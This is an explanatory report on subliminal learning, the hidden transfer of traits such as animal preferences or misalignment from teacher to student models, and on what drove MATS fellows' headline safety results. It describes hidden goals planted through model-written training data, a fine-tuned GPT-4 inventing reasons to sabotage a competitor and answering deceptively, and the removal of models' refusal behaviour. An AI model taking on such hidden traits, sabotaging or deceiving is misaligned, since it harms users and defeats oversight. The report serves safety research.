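The theorem covers only one very small training step and can't be used to predict how much of a trait will transfer. In practice, students take many steps and usually learn from sampled words or numbers, not from the teacher's exact output. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because the owl teacher had a special prompt and its weights had not changed. It fits the misaligned teacher better, because fine-tuning had changed its weights.

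### Recognising digits without seeing any

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect more cleanly with a small image classifier and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had the usual ten outputs for the digits, plus three extra outputs that stood for nothing. The researchers trained a teacher to recognise digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images that were not handwritten digits. The student still learned to classify digits.

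Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had reported a similar result years earlier. Their student model learned to recognise the digit 3 without any examples of it, but its training data included the teacher's scores for all ten digits on other images. The newer student was trained without images of digits or the teacher's scores for them.

According to the forum post *zroe1's shortform*, such a student learns roughly one direction for each extra output, so adding outputs lets it copy more of what the teacher learned.

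### Explanations based on tokens

Later researchers tried to find out which parts of the numbers transmit the trait. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation called *token entanglement*. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter vector, so it cannot adjust every score independently. Making "owl" more likely might also make "087" more likely. If so, a student that learns to write "087" more often would become more likely to say "owl".

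This explanation predicts that the student should say "owl" or "cat" more often in any context. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student trained to like cats never names them as its least favourite animal. The student seems to have learned a preference, not just a habit of using the word.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persisted when they removed entangled tokens from the training data. They attribute it instead to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different favourites would produce different numbers. For example, an owl teacher might continue a list with 4 where a cat teacher would continue it with 9. The effect disappeared when they excluded these positions from training.

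This is good evidence about where the information is, but it doesn't explain why learning a choice between 4 and 9 should make a model prefer owls. The information may also be less concentrated in other settings. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher. They generated lists of random numbers and estimated how much learning each number would push Llama 3.2 1B towards or away from choosing elephants. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but ignored the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly away from elephants. The model named elephants 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. Ignoring 27% of the numbers at random had almost no effect.

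When Long and Paulo ignored one tenth of the numbers at a time, the result changed steadily from the most pro-elephant tenth to the most anti-elephant tenth, so the effect did not depend on a few special tokens. The most useful numbers also differed between models, which fits the earlier failures to transfer traits to a different model. But Long and Paulo chose the numbers with the elephant in mind, so their experiment doesn't show how an ordinary teacher's data work.

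A related idea is that features for numbers and animals overlap because of superposition. In toy models, *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) found that suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning. The evidence from a language model was weaker because the teacher's numbers activated some features related to animals, but no more often than ordinary numbers did.

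### The student may learn a steering vector

In work supported by MATS, Blank and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, offer the most complete explanation so far. They argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The teacher's vector was the difference between its mean activations under the cat prompt and under a neutral one. They calculated the student's vector from how fine-tuning had changed its activations. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, but there was little similarity when the student was trained on ordinary numbers. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's new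 preference.

This also suggests why teacher and student must match. Adding a cat vector makes a model talk more about cats, but it also slightly changes the numbers the model chooses. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the same liking for cats. In another model, a cat vector would change the numbers differently. Steering Qwen with its own vectors helped it predict numbers from Qwen teachers, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the same numbers.

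If a prompt acts like a small added vector, the theorem's reasoning can also apply to the owl experiment, with the vector in place of a change in weights.

The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen's students generally learned to prefer the ones that steering could make Qwen prefer. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks were a partial exception, because steering easily produced a preference for them but the student learned it only after longer training.

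Two results suggest that steering vectors don't fully explain the effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students imitate the teacher's vector when the teacher was steered, but not when it was prompted. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, recovered the vector from a steered teacher's numbers, but early attempts with a prompted teacher failed. Blank and colleagues also accept that the vector does not account for the whole effect. The explanation is therefore convincing for steered teachers but probably only partial for prompted ones.

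### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a particular way of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 number lists per dataset and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters training can adjust. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite, in per cent.

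| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks, although the best rank varied between animals. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 but was almost absent in Llama 3.1.

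The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, a student trained with that prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The researchers recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen". Training had apparently tied the new preference to words that appeared in every example. An evaluation that uses a different prompt could therefore miss a trait.

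These experiments do not show that the original results were an artifact. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models there. Nief and colleagues acknowledge this and tested only open-weight models. Their findings apply more directly to the original Qwen experiments, which used LoRA at rank 8 and found the effect for only a few animals. Nief and colleagues tried other ranks and found the effect for more animals. They did not test misalignment, code or reasoning text. The digit classifier also showed the effect without LoRA.

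A month later, Feng (2026) showed in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that the pattern also depended on learning rate and dataset size. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each rank, low ranks passed on the trait well. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples, whatever the learning rate. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning nearly matched LoRA as the dataset grew towards a million examples.

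Variety in the data mattered, as training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than training 40 times on the same 10,000. This fits the divergence token explanation, because new lists contain new informative choices. That explanation doesn't show why higher ranks need more data. In a different experiment, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, models with higher ranks learned the trait better.

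Feng used the same Qwen model, so this is strong evidence that LoRA is not necessary. LoRA still makes the effect much easier to produce from small datasets.

### Stronger transfer from steered teachers

*Subliminal Steering*, which first came out in April 2026, gives further evidence that LoRA isn't required. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a steering vector to make the teacher favour an animal or a phrase, and added the vector while the teacher wrote numbers. Of the four open-weight models they tested, only Qwen showed a meaningful effect with ordinary prompted teachers, but all four did with steered teachers. With steering, the trait also transferred under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 examples.

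The method also worked for statements such as "AI is superior to humans", which teachers had failed to pass on when they were given the bias through a prompt. Students became more likely to produce these statements, although the probabilities stayed fairly low. The numbers contained more information about the bias than the students' answers suggested. The researchers trained a new vector on the numbers alone, and it closely resembled the teacher's. When they added this vector to the model's activations, GPT-4o could usually describe the original bias from the model's answers.

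Steered teachers are a stronger and more artificial case than the owl teacher, so these results show what is possible rather than what normally happens. Even with steered teachers, a trait could transfer well in one run and not at all in another.

Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent and concluded that language models need a method such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues obtained transfer without such a method, as did Morgulis and Hewitt. As with LoRA, the failures probably reflect unsuitable settings rather than a fixed limit.

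### Why so much data is needed

Random sampling may explain why students usually need thousands of examples. A teacher might give 4 a 30% probability and 9 a 29% probability, but the student is trained only on the number the teacher happened to write. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared training on such samples with training on the full probabilities. Training was limited to a single steering vector for the student, which made its progress easy to measure.

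The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when it had the full probabilities, but it fell well short even after tens of thousands when it had only sampled numbers. The trait affects some parts of the output only slightly, so the student has to amplify weak signals to recover it, which also amplifies the sampling noise. More examples reduce this noise.

Some forms of distillation use the teacher's full probabilities. If the result holds for ordinary fine-tuning, these forms could pass on a trait with much less data than the experiments with numbers suggest.

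### Models that handle images

Hatami and colleagues extended the work to models that read images and text. They trained a teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal, then had it count coloured shapes and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. The student trained on 8,000 of these answers. A control student trained on the same images with numbers from a teacher that had no preference.

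In the strongest case, the student chose the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control. The 9.9-percentage-point difference fell to 1.6 points when the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Preferences for facial features such as beards and hats transferred less, with differences of 1.3 to 3.5 points, some of which could be due to chance.

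The study therefore provides evidence of a modest and uneven effect in a new kind of model. All its student models were trained with rank-8 LoRA, so it can't help settle the dispute about LoRA.

A preference that a student model learns from numbers can also affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used such a student to process the text prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles did not carry over.

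### Training on model-written data

Filtering alone cannot guarantee that a teacher's traits will not transfer. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's removes much of the risk from data such as number lists, but this is often impractical because companies commonly use their own models to write training data for later versions. If a model cheats on its tasks, its successors could learn to cheat from reasoning that looks harmless.

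A different base model offers less protection when the data cover many topics. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* transferred positive sentiment toward, for example, Catholicism and Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text. Such text can contain faint associations with the person or idea, so this is not quite the same effect. It still matters to developers because ordinary training data resemble this text more than they resemble lists of numbers.

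Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, have it write useful training data, and publish the data. If someone then fine-tuned the same base model on those data, the resulting model might acquire the goal. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

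So far there is little evidence that specific, complex goals transfer in this way. The best results involve simple traits such as a favourite animal, which the *Nature* paper lists as a limitation. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the misalignment that transfers as modest, and as general rather than targeted. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which traits a dataset will pass on.

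Developers can at least record which model wrote their data and test the student for any bad traits the teacher is known to have. Those tests should include prompts like the ones used in training and measure probabilities as well as answers. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the student began to name cats. For traits nobody knows to look for, examining the model directly may work better. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights, including traits that did not appear in the generated images.

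## Is the mentor's research taste the common factor?

Four mentors worked on most of the headline results, so a good mentor probably helps. But a mentor's research taste alone doesn't explain these results, because several of the questions came from fellows or from accidents, and some papers have 40 times as many citations as others from the same mentor.

The usual explanation for fellows' successful projects is that a few mentors choose unusually good questions. This assumes that mentors choose the questions and can tell beforehand which ones will matter. If so, the successes should cluster around certain mentors, whose other projects should usually do well too.

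### Which mentors worked on the headline results

The successes cluster around a few researchers. Owain Evans co-authored four of the eleven headline results: the reversal curse, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and persona vectors. Alex Turner worked on both activation addition and its contrastive version, and Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was the senior author of the sycophancy and debate papers. Neel Nanda supervised the refusal work. He also supervised the transcoder work and the later study of emergent misalignment by Soligo and colleagues. The two remaining headline results are sparse autoencoders, from Lee Sharkey, and representation engineering, from Dan Hendrycks.

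The summer 2023 cohort shows a similar pattern. It had 15 mentors, but just six of them co-authored 17 of the 18 papers that MATS lists. The list exaggerates the concentration somewhat, because it leaves out contrastive activation addition, which probably belongs to this cohort. Several of the other nine mentors worked on more speculative problems, which may lead to fewer papers.

Being an author is not the same as being the mentor. Jack Lindsey, not Evans, mentored the fellows who led the persona vectors paper.

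### The debate paper

Perez's stream contributed to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which won a best-paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The paper's second and third authors were MATS fellows.

The paper is about how people could check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers gave two strong models information that a judge lacked. Each model argued for a different answer, and the judge, either a weaker model or a person, chose between them. According to MATS's summary, model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% of the time in a simple baseline. People were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Debate therefore removed just over half of the model judges' errors and 70% of the people's.

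Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the truth, although it could easily have helped the debaters mislead them. But the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having more information. Debate may work less well when a model can follow reasoning that the judge cannot.

### What the mentors say about taste

In his 2025 call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda says his main role is to "lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own". For him, taste includes choosing a problem, knowing when to give up on it, designing an experiment that rules out other explanations, and judging when the evidence is strong enough. These skills take a long time to learn because feedback is slow, but a mentor who has them can change the course of a project in a short meeting. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week.

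Nanda advises new researchers to predict what their mentor will say before asking, so that they learn taste faster. If the answer surprises them, they should find out what the mentor knew that they did not.

Perez relies more on quick experiments. He says he does not have especially strong intuitions about alignment. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes often spending about a day testing an idea, then writing up the results and motivation and asking other researchers for comments. The most useful criticism at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded. He is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day or the first one takes a month to set up.

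He finds that projects making slow progress can waste the most time, because there is always some reason to continue. He advises comparing a project with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. He once hired a company to write questions for testing models, and each batch took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting language models to write the questions, which produced hundreds of tests. He dropped his other project to pursue this one.

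Evans looks for ideas that people discuss but cannot yet measure, such as whether a model is aware of its own situation. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2024), he says he develops ideas mostly alone with pen and paper, and through conversations. He then tests them cheaply by fine-tuning models through OpenAI's service. Evans told 80,000 Hours that his team checked whether the emergent misalignment result was surprising by asking a small group to predict it without revealing what they had found, and that people did not expect it.

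A commenter on Perez's interview called this quick, experimental style "a recipe for very mediocre projects", arguing that someone else would probably do any work that was easy and already widely discussed. Perez replied that some promising ideas get too little work, so carrying them out quickly and well can make a large difference. He thinks the disagreement is partly about whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

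The headline results partly support both views. Other groups arrived at steering by subtraction, sparse autoencoders and the reversal curse at about the same time as the fellows, which fits the commenter's view. Debate fits Perez's view better, because researchers had proposed it as a safety method years before his stream helped test it.

### Who chose the questions

Mentors supplied the starting idea for some of the best-known results. Turner suggested the cheese vector that led to activation addition, and Sharkey had already tried sparse autoencoders before the MATS project.

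The search for a single refusal direction was Andy Arditi's idea, and Nanda did not expect much from it. Researchers discovered both the reversal curse and emergent misalignment by accident while working on other projects. In these cases, the mentor's taste probably mattered more for recognising a promising result and testing it well than for choosing the question.

Some of Evans's papers have led to much more follow-up work than others, and he says this is "hard to predict in advance".

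When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 fellows about their mentors, roughly a quarter said they had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter said they were given a project or picked one from a list. The rest were somewhere in between, so mentors influenced most projects but did not usually dictate them.

In the same survey, 61% of fellows said that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor. Fellows who published their work tended to credit their mentor with a larger share. This is good evidence that mentors matter, but weaker evidence that their research taste does, because mentors also provide contacts, encouragement and technical advice. Fellows whose papers went well may also have been more inclined to credit their mentor. When MATS asked fellows how much the programme had improved their ability to adjust a research direction independently, the average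 answer was 6.9 out of 10.

Turner and Cloud quote one former fellow who says that Turner made it feel safe to have many ideas and change course often. Another says that Cloud, who was a fellow in the stream before becoming its co-mentor, taught him to design and run experiments efficiently. These quotations come from a page for recruiting new fellows, so they are probably more favourable than average.

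### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS tries to select mentors for the quality of their research. After the winter 2023–24 programme, it planned an advisory board to help with this. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to take about 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for only about 80 fellows.

Twelve advisors rated MATS's mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and the median applicant received ratings from four of them. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, along with some between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research topics. It based the number of fellows each mentor could have on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, on ratings from earlier fellows and research managers.

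MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the specific project. So MATS does not assume that the mentor always chooses the question.

Nanda, Perez and Sharkey were among the advisors, who could have favoured research like their own. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves, and the results do not suggest a strong bias towards interpretability. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, but MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 applicants in that field, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. After one reader complained that outsiders could not judge the process from summary statistics, MATS published most of the advisors' names.

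This system came too late to explain most of the headline results. In summer 2023, the MATS executive team decided how many fellows each mentor could take, based on where it thought another fellow would add the most value.

### Comparing papers from the same mentor

If a mentor's taste were the main cause of success, papers from the same mentor should have fairly similar influence. The table shows the summer 2023 mentors with at least two papers on the MATS list. MATS counted the citations for Nanda's papers in April and May 2026 and those for the other papers in August.

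| Mentor among the authors | Citations for each paper |
|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | 924, 390, 49 |
| Owain Evans | 461, 123, 52, 11 |
| Ethan Perez | 244, 26 |
| Jeffrey Ladish | 173, 35 |
| Neel Nanda | 149, 60, 48, 22, 6 |

Citation counts vary widely within each row. Evans's most cited paper, *The Reversal Curse*, has about 42 times as many citations as *Tell, Don't Show*, though both are about what models learn from statements in their training data. Nanda's papers range from 6 citations, for a study of how a model continues common German phrases, to 149, for the study of the sentiment direction.

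On a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 100 citations counts the same as going from 100 to 1,000, differences between the five mentors' averages account for about 26% of the variation in citation counts. Randomly assigning the same 16 papers to groups of the same sizes would give about 27% on average. These counts therefore give no sign that the mentor matters, although 16 papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

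The next summer's list has a similar spread. By December 2025, the refusal paper had 389 citations, while two other papers with Nanda on the MATS list had 48 and 8. Three papers with Perez had 69, 24 and 20.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how good a research question is. One of Nanda's summer 2023 papers explained about 77% of the effect of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. This was an unusually complete account, but few researchers needed to know about that head. Another showed that changing activations along a direction can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. This is an important warning for work on steering and refusal, but the paper had only 48 citations.

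The comparison also leaves out projects that never became papers. MATS had already selected all these mentors, so they may all have better taste than most researchers. If so, comparing them with one another would not show the full effect of taste. Nanda reports that all his recent fellows have published a paper at a top machine learning conference as joint first author. His supervision may help fellows produce solid work reliably, even if neither he nor they can predict which paper will become famous.

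### Strong applicants, large audiences and many projects

Well-known mentors may do well partly because they attract strong applicants. Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice, and he looks for good taste, among other things. About 32 people then take his remote course, and roughly eight continue to the research phase. Some already have several good papers, although five of the eight in one cohort had little experience with interpretability. Nanda has seen the participants do research before he starts supervising their papers.

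Some evidence suggests that written applications reveal only part of this ability. In *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a site separate from MATS's own, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Selection could still be the explanation, because a research trial like Nanda's may reveal much more than an application form. Everyone in the analysis had also passed the selection process, which makes differences between fellows harder to predict.

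A famous mentor also has a larger audience, which could increase the citations of everything they publish. Evans, for example, writes a Twitter thread for each new paper. But the size of his audience can't explain why one of his papers has 461 citations and another has 11, unless he promoted them very differently.

The number of projects may matter more than research taste. Nanda says he has mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers in three years. According to MATS, Owain Evans has mentored more than 30 people through MATS and other programmes. Evans also recruits through the Astra Fellowship and expects to hire some of its fellows permanently, which gives him more collaborators and more chances of a major result.

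Suppose every paper had a 1 in 15 chance of becoming a headline result, whoever supervised it. A mentor with 30 papers would have an 87% chance of at least one success, while a mentor with three papers would have a 19% chance. The mentors with the most papers would appear to have the best taste, even if everyone chose equally good questions. However, better taste may allow mentors to take on more fellows, so the number of projects is not entirely separate from taste as an explanation.

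### What evidence would separate these explanations

MATS could test the effect of applicant quality with data from its matching process. Two mentors sometimes want the same applicant, who can join only one. If fellows who joined the more successful mentor later did better than equally sought-after fellows who went elsewhere, applicant quality would be a less likely explanation.

Another possible comparison is between candidates who narrowly earned a place with Nanda and those who narrowly missed one. In one cohort, five who missed out found other MATS mentors. They were probably about as able as the weakest successful candidates, but so few people are near the cut-off that the comparison would need data from many cohorts.

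To separate the effect of a mentor's taste from that of their audience, independent researchers could rate project proposals without knowing who the mentor was. Before seeing any results, mentors could also record which of their projects they expect to matter. Evans made roughly this kind of prediction publicly when he told 80,000 Hours that he would like to see more work on deliberately misaligned models, to test whether existing safety methods catch them, and on better ways to measure a model's character. His recommendation could attract researchers to these topics, so private predictions would be a fairer test.

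Comparing mentors by their success rate per project would account for how many projects each one supervised. This would require a record of every project, including those that fellows abandoned, which lists of published papers alone don't provide.

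## Did timing, compute and extra time make the difference?

Timing helped with some of the headline results, mainly those that needed a chat model with public weights or a strong model that outsiders could fine-tune. Compute made very little difference, because the best-documented experiments needed little of it. Extra time helped fellows turn findings into papers more than it helped them make the discoveries.

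### How new were the models?

For each headline result, the table lists a model or service the work relied on and the number of calendar months from its release to the first public report of the result.

| Result | First public | Model or service | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | May 2023 | GPT-2-XL | November 2019 | 42 |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | GPT-4, to describe features | March 2023 | 6 |
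| Reversal curse | September 2023 | GPT-3 fine-tuning | December 2021 | 21 |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | October 2023 | Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | 5 |
| Debate | February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3 |
| Refusal direction | June 2024 | Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | 11 |
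| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | GPT-4o fine-tuning | August 2024 | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | GPT-4.1 fine-tuning | April 2025 | 3 |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 10 |

The median result appeared six months after the release of the model it used, and nine of the eleven appeared within a year. However, researchers tend to choose a recent model whether they need it or not, so a short lag is weak evidence that the release made the work possible. A better test is whether an older model would have been good enough.

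### Results that could have come earlier

Activation addition is the clearest case, because neither the model nor the idea was new. OpenAI released GPT-2-XL in 2019 (ADTmag, *OpenAI Language Model Update*), three and a half years before Alex Turner's stream steered it. Turner and colleagues note that by 2016 researchers could add a smile to a generated image by moving along a direction in the model.

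Two newer developments probably mattered more than the model. The stream's own maze experiment came out two months before the GPT-2-XL post, and the team also had TransformerLens, a free library from 2022 for reading and changing a language model's activations. Arditi's team later used TransformerLens for its early work on refusal.

Researchers could also have found the reversal curse earlier, because developers had been able to fine-tune GPT-3 since 2021. Only the celebrity test needed GPT-4. Subliminal learning appeared three months after GPT-4.1, but the effect also occurs in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which researchers could have trained many years earlier.

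### Results that needed a recent model

The refusal work needed a model with public weights that refuses harmful requests. GPT-2-XL has public weights but no safety training, so the experiment would have been much harder a year before Llama 2 Chat. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso posted their first results on Llama 2 five months after its release. The final paper also covered Qwen chat models and Llama 3, which came out two months before the paper. These later models broadened the evidence, but the project had started without them.

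The role of timing is less clear for emergent misalignment. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to all paying developers on 20 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and the first paper appeared six months later. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, so the stronger model made it easier to notice.

But a fellow in another programme had already reported a similar effect in April 2024, ten months before the emergent misalignment paper. Sam Svenningsen worked on *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs* (Svenningsen, 2024) in the Astra Fellowship, with Evan Hubinger as mentor. He fine-tuned GPT-4 on 10 to 20 coding examples, some of which contained security flaws. In those examples, the model wrote that it had noticed a reason to insert a flaw, but did not give the reason. After fine-tuning, the model invented its own reasons, such as sabotaging a competitor, and sometimes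 gave deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

This earlier result was weaker in two ways. The training examples openly mentioned bad code, so readers objected that the behaviour was less "unprompted" than the title suggested. Svenningsen also didn't systematically test answers to questions unrelated to code, and described them only as a demonstration. Betley and colleagues removed the hints, added control models and measured how often the misalignment occurred.

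People in the field knew about the earlier work, since Anthropic listed it as an example of relevant research when it announced its fellowship. A suitable model was available by early 2024, and the later paper probably succeeded more because of its better experiment than because of the release of GPT-4o fine-tuning.

Such opportunities can also close. OpenAI stopped accepting new users on its fine-tuning platform in May 2026, according to an update to its *GPT-4o fine-tuning*, although existing users could still train models for some months. A new group trying to repeat the GPT-4o experiment would now have to use a different model.

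### Discoveries made at the same time

For activation addition, sparse autoencoders and the reversal curse, another group independently published similar work within a month, so the conditions for finding these results were probably already in place.

Other researchers were also changing refusal by editing a model's internals. Arditi and colleagues, who reported the refusal direction, cite several such studies from 2023 and 2024. One added steering vectors to get around refusal, another switched off selected neurons, and a third removed parts of the network that were important for safety. None reported a single direction that controlled refusal across many models, but researchers were clearly moving towards that question.

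These coincidences suggest that timing mattered, but not that a particular model release was responsible. GPT-2-XL had been available for years before two groups thought of similar ways to steer language models. Shared ideas are a better explanation in some cases. For instance, both teams working on sparse autoencoders started from the theory of superposition, which Anthropic had set out in detail in 2022.

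The comparison is also slightly biased, because people look harder for rival discoveries of famous results. Obscure fellowship papers may have had just as many.

### How much fellows can spend

Both programmes give fellows a budget for compute, the processing power needed to train and run models.

| Programme and cohort | Budget per fellow per month |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cohort (2025) | about $10,000 |
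| Anthropic, current | about $15,000 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $4,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | up to $16,000 |
| MATS, summer 2027 | $8,000 |

Anthropic's first figure also had to cover other research costs, such as paying people to produce data. Its current figure, from its latest call for applicants, is for compute alone and comes to about $60,000 over four months. MATS offered $12,000 for all of summer 2026 and advertises $24,000 for summer 2027. The table divides both by three because MATS counts its 12 weeks as three months when it sets stipends. The remaining figures, for MATS's autumn and winter programs, were already monthly. MATS offers non-technical tracks up to $8,000 a month in winter 2027.

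The MATS budgets in the table all date from after the MATS headline results, so they do not show what those fellows could spend. The first Anthropic budget is more relevant, because subliminal learning and persona vectors both appeared about four months after its cohort was due to start.

### What the experiments cost

The main emergent misalignment experiment can be priced roughly. The training data contained 6,000 examples. If each had 400 tokens, which is only a guess, one pass through the data would use 2.4 million tokens. GPT-4o training cost $25 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), so the cost would be

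2.4 × $25 = $60

Asking the finished model eight questions 100 times each, with 200-token answers, would add about $2.40 at OpenAI's price of $15 per million output tokens. Scoring the answers would cost extra. A real project also needs controls and repeated runs, but 40 training runs of this size would cost $2,400, about a quarter of one month's budget for a fellow in Anthropic's first cohort.

The refusal work was cheap for a different reason. The method needs no further training, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in compute. That estimate covers only applying the finished method to one model. The research covered 13 models, four with more than 30 billion parameters, and must have cost much more. The team thanks Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, for providing compute, so the fellowship did not supply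 all of it.

Turner and colleagues report using a single Nvidia RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card, for their work on GPT-2-XL. They found most of their example prompt pairs in minutes, and Turner got several of the striking results in his first hour with the technique. The sparse autoencoders in the MATS paper took similarly little compute to train.

Access to the right model could matter more than the amount of compute. Outsiders describe their attempts to reproduce the effect in the comments on *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of research ideas that two of the original researchers posted. One trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure code and saw no misalignment, but sampled only five answers per question. Another trained Llama 3.3 70B and got one clearly misaligned answer, then asked the same question 1,000 more times without getting another as bad. A later commenter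 explains that Llama models do become misaligned, but need different data, such as the risky financial advice that MATS fellows had written.

GPT-4o was therefore an unusually good model for discovering the effect, but any paying developer could fine-tune it. Once better datasets existed, much smaller models were enough to study the effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, for example, used LoRA on a model with 4 billion parameters.

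Anthropic told its first fellows that every project would use public interfaces and open models, so neither of the program's two headline results depended on private access to Claude's weights. Larger projects have needed private access to a model's weights, so only OpenAI could train sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and only Anthropic could train them on Claude.

If fellows in a cohort have roughly the same compute budget, compute also can't explain why one paper gets hundreds of citations and another gets ten. It may still help indirectly, because cheap experiments let fellows try more ideas and drop the bad ones early.

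### What happened in the 2024 extension

MATS's main phase lasted ten weeks in early 2024. Fellows said that by the end they had just built up momentum and were far from having strong results to publish. Of the 50 who applied for the extension, 36 got in and continued from 1 April to 25 July.

About 75% of the 36 fellows published their research as a paper, a forum post or a collection of code. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of the published work was accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the fellows, but in the main text it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. The first version would mean roughly 15 people and the second roughly 21.

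Neither version shows how much the extra months helped, because MATS gives no figures for fellows who did not get an extension. The fellows who got one already had a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers rated highly and independent funding, so they would probably have published more than the others anyway. The surveys were also small, with 16 and 18 responses, and fellows were evenly split between falling below, meeting and exceeding their own goals for output.

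Fellows' accounts of how they used the time are more persuasive. Many said the extension was the only part of MATS in which they produced work others could easily read and assess. The deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, also fell in May, after the main phase ended.

The refusal paper fits this pattern. Work on it began before MATS and continued in the winter main phase, and the paper came out on 17 June 2024, during the extension period. Its acknowledgements include the London office where many extension fellows worked. Contrastive activation addition appeared in December 2023, which is also consistent with a summer project that fellows finished during an extension.

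Other results needed less time, or needed it for a different purpose. The post on GPT-2-XL was public by May 2023, but the paper's tests on LLaMA-3 could not have been run before that model came out in April 2024. Other researchers had already built on the method by then, so the extra year strengthened the evidence for an idea that had already spread.

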